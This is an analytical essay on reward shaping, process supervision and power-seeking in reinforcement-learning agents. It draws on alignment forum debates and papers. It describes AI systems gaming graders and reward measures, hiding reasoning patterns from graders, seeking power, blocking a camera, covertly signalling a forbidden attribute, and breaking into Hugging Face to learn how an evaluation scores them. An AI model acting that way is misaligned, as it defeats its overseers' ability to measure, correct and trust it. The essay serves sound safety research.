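Steven Byrnes objected that an agent could have enough structure to learn well and still find solutions its programmers never imagined. His first example was MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero. Someone who reads its source code before training can predict that it will tend to win at chess, but not how it will play. His second was humanity. He doubted that anyone who studied the human brain's structure and drives could have foreseen that a civilisation of people would invent nuclear weapons.

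Byrnes also thought that porby's doubt about very sparse rewards applied only to known techniques. A future system might learn its own model of any part of the world, or work out its own intermediate rewards for whatever goal it has. It would then have dense feedback without using any of the designer's ideas about how to reach the goal. AlphaZero's value estimate already does something like this within a board game.

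Porby agreed that MuZero finds unforeseen strategies, but placed it on a spectrum between blind search through every possible policy and training on correct answers, nearer the second. Porby argued that using an agent safely requires knowing the scope of its optimisation, which is possible without knowing its strategies. Someone who can't predict a chess-trained MuZero's moves can still predict that it won't acquire plans for the world outside the game. Porby accepted that improved versions in more general environments would be more worrying.

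The two writers therefore disagreed less than they first seemed to. An agent's scope, meaning what it could affect, is easier to predict than its route and is often what people most need to know. But the game itself limits MuZero's scope. A chess program can act only on the pieces, whether its reward is sparse or dense. An agent with an internet connection has no such limit, and intermediate rewards can't supply one unless they also penalize acting outside the task.

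A third commenter doubted that constraints during training keep a very capable system safe. A developer could train a network to copy a computer processor so exactly that the optimiser has only one possible solution, yet the finished network could run any program. A developer could also train one agent by RL and a second to imitate it step by step. The second agent would learn from dense feedback but behave like the first.

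This objection matters little for a robot vacuum, which does one job, but much more for a language model, whose users can ask it for almost anything. Porby similarly concedes that a prompt or further training can lead a model that only predicts text to predict, and so produce, the behaviour of something with long-term goals. Knowing how a general-purpose model's learning was constrained may therefore not help us much in predicting what it does once someone gives it a new task.

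### Sparse rewards and power

Demski (2024), in *o1 is a bad idea*, applied the worry to o1, the OpenAI language model that learned through RL to reason at length before answering. He thought earlier models mostly did what they appeared to be doing, so a model asked for help with taxes was basically trying to help with taxes. Because o1's training rewarded anything that improved its answers, he feared that developers would have to specify their values exactly right to avoid disaster.

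The dispute that followed was about instrumental convergence, the tendency for very different goals to require the same means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. If an agent is rewarded only at the end of a long task, training strengthens whatever made success more likely, and these means help with most tasks. *All of Noosphere89's Comments + Replies* argued that AI systems get far denser feedback than evolution gave people, so they should be much less inclined to seek power. Demski conceded that this might be true of really dense feedback, but thought the industry was moving away from it.

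Noosphere89 expected systems with sparse feedback to be uncompetitive until long after AI had automated alignment research. Demski suggested several ways in which sparse rewards might work well, such as rewarding a model only for a complete formal proof or for winning a text-based game. But they meant different things by "sparse". Noosphere89 had in mind goals that take one to ten years with no reward along the way, while Demski was thinking of chess. Later evidence supported Demski's claim in his sense of the word, since DeepSeek-R1 became a strong reasoner with rewards for its final answers and their format, but the longer goals remain untested.

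Noosphere89 also pointed out that chess programs have long been superhuman without trying to take over anything. Demski replied that chess is a closed world in which power means control of the board, while language models deal with the real world. Noosphere89 agreed that chess was an extreme case and expected more realistic agents to seek power, at least locally, to accomplish their tasks.

A local goal can still lead to actions with wide effects. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how an evaluation would score them. The break-in is a reason to doubt that an agent will seek only what its task requires, though nobody has established that sparse rewards caused it.

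Dense rewards alone don't remove the incentive to seek power. Farquhar and colleagues' ordinary agents received step rewards and still learned to block a camera. Noosphere89's argument works better if, as in MONA, a step gets no credit for what happens later.

### Supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, had already proposed this kind of oversight as a general policy. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), they recommended building AI systems from reasoning steps that people understand and supervising those steps directly, rather than training a whole system to produce good final results by whatever means it finds.

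Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that a system trained on outcomes may learn to game the measure of success, with disastrous effects if it is powerful enough. They also argued that training on people's judgments of the reasoning would be useful for long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, where nobody can wait for the outcome and use it as a training signal. They expected that developers who came to depend on outcome-based training would find it hard to leave, so they wanted the field to choose early.

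The usefulness argument reverses part of the case against shaping. If a task has no measurable outcome, training without step rewards may produce an agent that optimises a poor substitute for the outcome, such as how much a forecast impresses readers today, rather than a freer and more capable agent.

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023), Byrnes examined Holden Karnofsky's version of a related proposal, in which people judge an AI's step without waiting to see its eventual results, and training uses only that judgement. Byrnes thought this could stop people from rewarding manipulation they had failed to notice. It would not deal with an AI that behaved well throughout training and turned on people later.

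His larger complaint was about the alignment tax, the performance or money a developer gives up to make a system safer. He expected the tax to be very large, possibly infinite, at the level of capability where alignment matters, because an AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. He noted that this expectation depended on his view of how such AI will work. In MONA's experiments, the agents lost almost none of the performance their designers wanted, but the tasks were small and the overseer already understood a good solution.

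Supervising steps also depends on people being able to see what matters in them. When a commenter suggested that OpenAI might have used process supervision for o1, Demski replied that a grader could reward readable reasoning and still miss patterns in the wording that only the model uses. He thought supervision would help more if the model's reasoning still had to work after someone paraphrased it. A paraphrase that varies the wording enough destroys a hidden pattern but keeps the meaning.

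### What designers don't know

Reward shaping limits an agent most on problems its designers understand least, which is also where superhuman help would be most valuable. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard reinforcement learning textbook, make this case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect human data to matter less as agents learn from long streams of their own experience.

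Silver and Sutton distinguish between rewarding an action for what an expert thinks of it beforehand and rewarding it for what it leads to, much as a person can judge a cake by its recipe or by eating it. In their view, relying on judgements made beforehand usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent can't discover strategies that the judge fails to appreciate. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

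Silver and Sutton want rewards that can change with user feedback, rather than a single fixed reward. If a user asked an agent to improve her fitness, for example, the agent's reward would depend on measurements such as her heart rate and sleep, and her feedback would adjust which measurements count. They think this could make misguided rewards correctable. They also acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that agents that reason less like people may be harder to interpret.

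Their argument is convincing where the result is hard to fake. A proof checker rejects a false proof however well it reads, and accepts a valid one even if it looks strange. Health measurements are much easier to exploit. Byrnes imagines an agent that forces its user to do endless cardio training by threatening to kill her. Her heart measurements and step count would look excellent, but she could not safely give the feedback that was supposed to correct the reward.

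In *There's a potential failure mode where RL (e.g. RLVR or otherwise) is necessary to get powerful capabilities*, two forum writers each raise half of the problem. (RLVR is RL with rewards that a program can verify.) One has argued since about 2020 that RL is necessary for powerful capabilities. The other replies that a system at or above human level, if trained with RL, will inevitably find flaws in how people rate it. Proofs that pass a checker may be an exception.

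An overseer can recognise a good step without being able to invent it. People often understand solutions they would never have found, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves got better at choosing them. Rewarding steps that the overseer understands therefore sets a higher ceiling than rewarding steps from the designer's own plan. It would still have ruled out AlphaGo's move 37 if the overseer had needed to see the move's value in advance.

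That loss matters to the extent that getting what people want requires strategies they can't understand. In his answer to Leong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that people could get almost everything they want without such strategies, and would need them only for abilities wildly beyond human ones. He therefore wanted to avoid training that teaches models incomprehensible strategies, as well as training on results that models can, and often do, fake. He gave no evidence for his guess, and it would be hard to test before such abilities exist.

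### The labour of judging steps

Human feedback on every step can also defeat the purpose of automating a task. A person who spent ten seconds judging each of the roughly 20,000 decisions in one match of Dota 2 would need more than 55 hours, and an agent needs a huge number of matches to learn the game. If only experts can judge the steps, the agent's progress also depends on how much of their time a developer can buy.

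This objection applies to ongoing human judgement, not to rewards that designers write once, as OpenAI's staff did for Dota 2. A written reward saves labour because nobody has to watch the agent earn it, but for the same reason people may not notice when the agent starts to exploit it.

A learned grader falls between the two. It saves labour, but a model in training can learn to exploit its errors. Developers can check a random sample of its verdicts, though larger samples take more work. Sampling will soon reveal a common error, but a rare one that earns a lot of reward may spread through the model's behaviour before anyone samples it.

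People can also save labour by waiting to see whether a plan worked and rewarding only the result. Byrnes suggests giving a person a reward button to press only when she is confident that she won't regret it. This makes rewards rare, but he expects future agents to learn well from rare rewards. Waiting for results would avoid some of the errors of judging a plan by how good it sounds. But rewarding only the result leaves out her ideas about how the agent should achieve it, so it gives up the predictability that step rewards were meant to provide. A capable agent might also try to take control of the button.

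Greenblatt worried that companies would use too little careful feedback on individual steps, because making a model bigger is easier than paying for the human labour this feedback requires. He thought such feedback could make AI useful before models became much smarter. If he is right, some of the money spent on this labour for safety would also improve capability.

### Rivals

A developer who accepts a ceiling may simply lose customers to one who doesn't. In the discussion of *o1 is a bad idea*, one commenter ranked four ways to build advanced language models:

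1. Models with light RL, organised by software that people wrote.
2. Models trained to reason at length, with measures to keep their reasoning honest and readable.
3. The same models without those measures, whose reasoning drifts into a private language.
4. Models that reason in streams of numbers instead of words.

The commenter predicted that each design on the list would be less safe and more capable than the one before it, and that companies would gladly move down the list. The ranking is about how readable a model's reasoning is, but the same commercial pressure would apply to a model whose actions are easier to predict.

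Even so, one developer's restraint can reduce risk without agreement from the others. Suppose two developers each deploy an agent with an independent 5% chance of causing a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is 9.75%. If one developer reduces its own risk to 1%, the total falls to 5.95%, and if both do, it falls to 1.99%. The first developer's restraint removes about 4 percentage points whether or not the second does the same. However, if the first developer's customers move to the riskier agent, that agent will do more work and have more opportunities to fail, which offsets part of the benefit.

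Leong thought some governance efforts might succeed and give people the option of accepting less powerful systems. Rules about reward design would be hard to enforce, because an inspector can't easily tell from a finished agent which rewards produced it. A rule about behaviour, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in testing, is easier to check and leaves developers free to meet it in the least burdensome way.

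### Forbidding instead of prescribing

Designers might give up less capability by ruling out bad actions than by rewarding good ones. In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, they can do this by setting a limit *d* on harm and choosing the policy π that solves

max<sub>π</sub> E[return] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

where the cost counts whatever the designers want to avoid, such as collisions. E means the average over many episodes. The return can stay sparse, and any policy that stays within the limit remains available.

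The designer could penalize the vacuum for knocking over the lamp and leave the hallway out of the reward. The vacuum could still discover the shorter route under the table. The penalty for leaving the hide-and-seek arena worked similarly.

The weakness of this approach is that the designer has to list the bad actions. Suppose 10 of the methods that complete a task are harmful, and she forbids 8 of them. The risk may fall by much less than 80%, because an optimiser searches for the method with the highest reward, and if cheating earns a high reward, that may be one of the two she missed. Farquhar and colleagues' loan agent similarly avoided the forbidden mention of nationality but signalled it in a subtler way.

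Prescribing a route protects against unlisted harms better than forbidding bad actions does, because it discourages every departure from the route, harmless or not. Forbidding bad actions sacrifices less capability when the designer can describe the harms more completely than the good solutions. She can probably do so for a warehouse robot that has to stay behind a barrier. For an agent that writes and runs software on the open internet, the list of harms may be as hard to complete as the list of good solutions.

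### A worked decision

The choice comes down to how much value the ceiling costs, how much risk it removes and how bad a failure would be. As an illustration, suppose an unrestricted agent produces a value of 1 when it works and fails 5% of the time. An agent held to its designer's route produces 0.7 when it works and fails 1% of the time. A failure produces nothing useful and costs L, measured in multiples of the full value. The expected values are

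- unrestricted: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05L = 0.95 − 0.05L
- held to the route: 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.01L = 0.693 − 0.01L

Accepting the ceiling is better when 0.04L is more than 0.257, which means the loss from a failure, L, is more than about 6.4 times the full value. The loss from a warehouse fire would probably be well above that threshold, but the loss from a broken lamp might not reach it.

A developer can also use neither agent, which has a value of 0. The unrestricted agent is worse than nothing once L exceeds 19, and the restricted one once L exceeds about 69. Accepting the ceiling is therefore the best choice only when the loss from a failure is between 6.4 and about 69 times the full value. If a failure would be catastrophic, a 1% risk is far too high, and a developer who relies on shaping alone should not deploy the agent.

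The lower threshold depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In each row below, the unrestricted agent still has a value of 1 and a 5% risk:

| Value of the restricted agent when it works | Its risk of failure | Restriction pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 1.5 times full value |
| 0.7 | 1% | 6.4 times |
| 0.3 | 1% | 16.3 times |
| 0.7 | 3% | 13.6 times |
| 0.7 | 4% | 27.8 times |
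| 0.7 | 5% | It never pays |

In the last row, both agents fail equally often, so the restricted one only produces less. The whole comparison therefore depends on the assumed fall from 5% to 1%, which is also the assumption with the least evidence. Better predictions reduce risk only if somebody acts on them, for instance by moving the lamp out of the hallway. If the added rewards give the agent something new to exploit, its risk of failure can rise above 5%.

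The value assigned to the unrestricted agent may also be too high. It is the best performance the task allows, which an agent with a sparse reward might never reach. If such an agent in practice achieves only 0.6 when it works, its expected value is 0.57 before any penalty for failure. The shaped agent, at 0.693, is then better even without that penalty, and it is also safer.

In reply to Leong, Greenblatt argued that avoiding RL might force a developer to use a smarter model to get the same amount of useful work, and he thinks much of the danger comes from how smart a model is. The same could apply to a developer who makes up for a shaping ceiling with a more capable model. Suppose the larger, restricted model brings the value back up to 1. However harmful a failure would be, this model is better than the unrestricted agent if it fails 3% of the time and worse if its greater intelligence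 raises the failure rate to 6%. In the second case, the restriction has made things more dangerous.

Unpredictable behaviour can also stop a developer from releasing an agent. In the worked example, even if failures did no harm beyond the lost work, a 27% chance of having to shelve the unrestricted agent would cancel its advantage, provided the developer could always release the restricted one.
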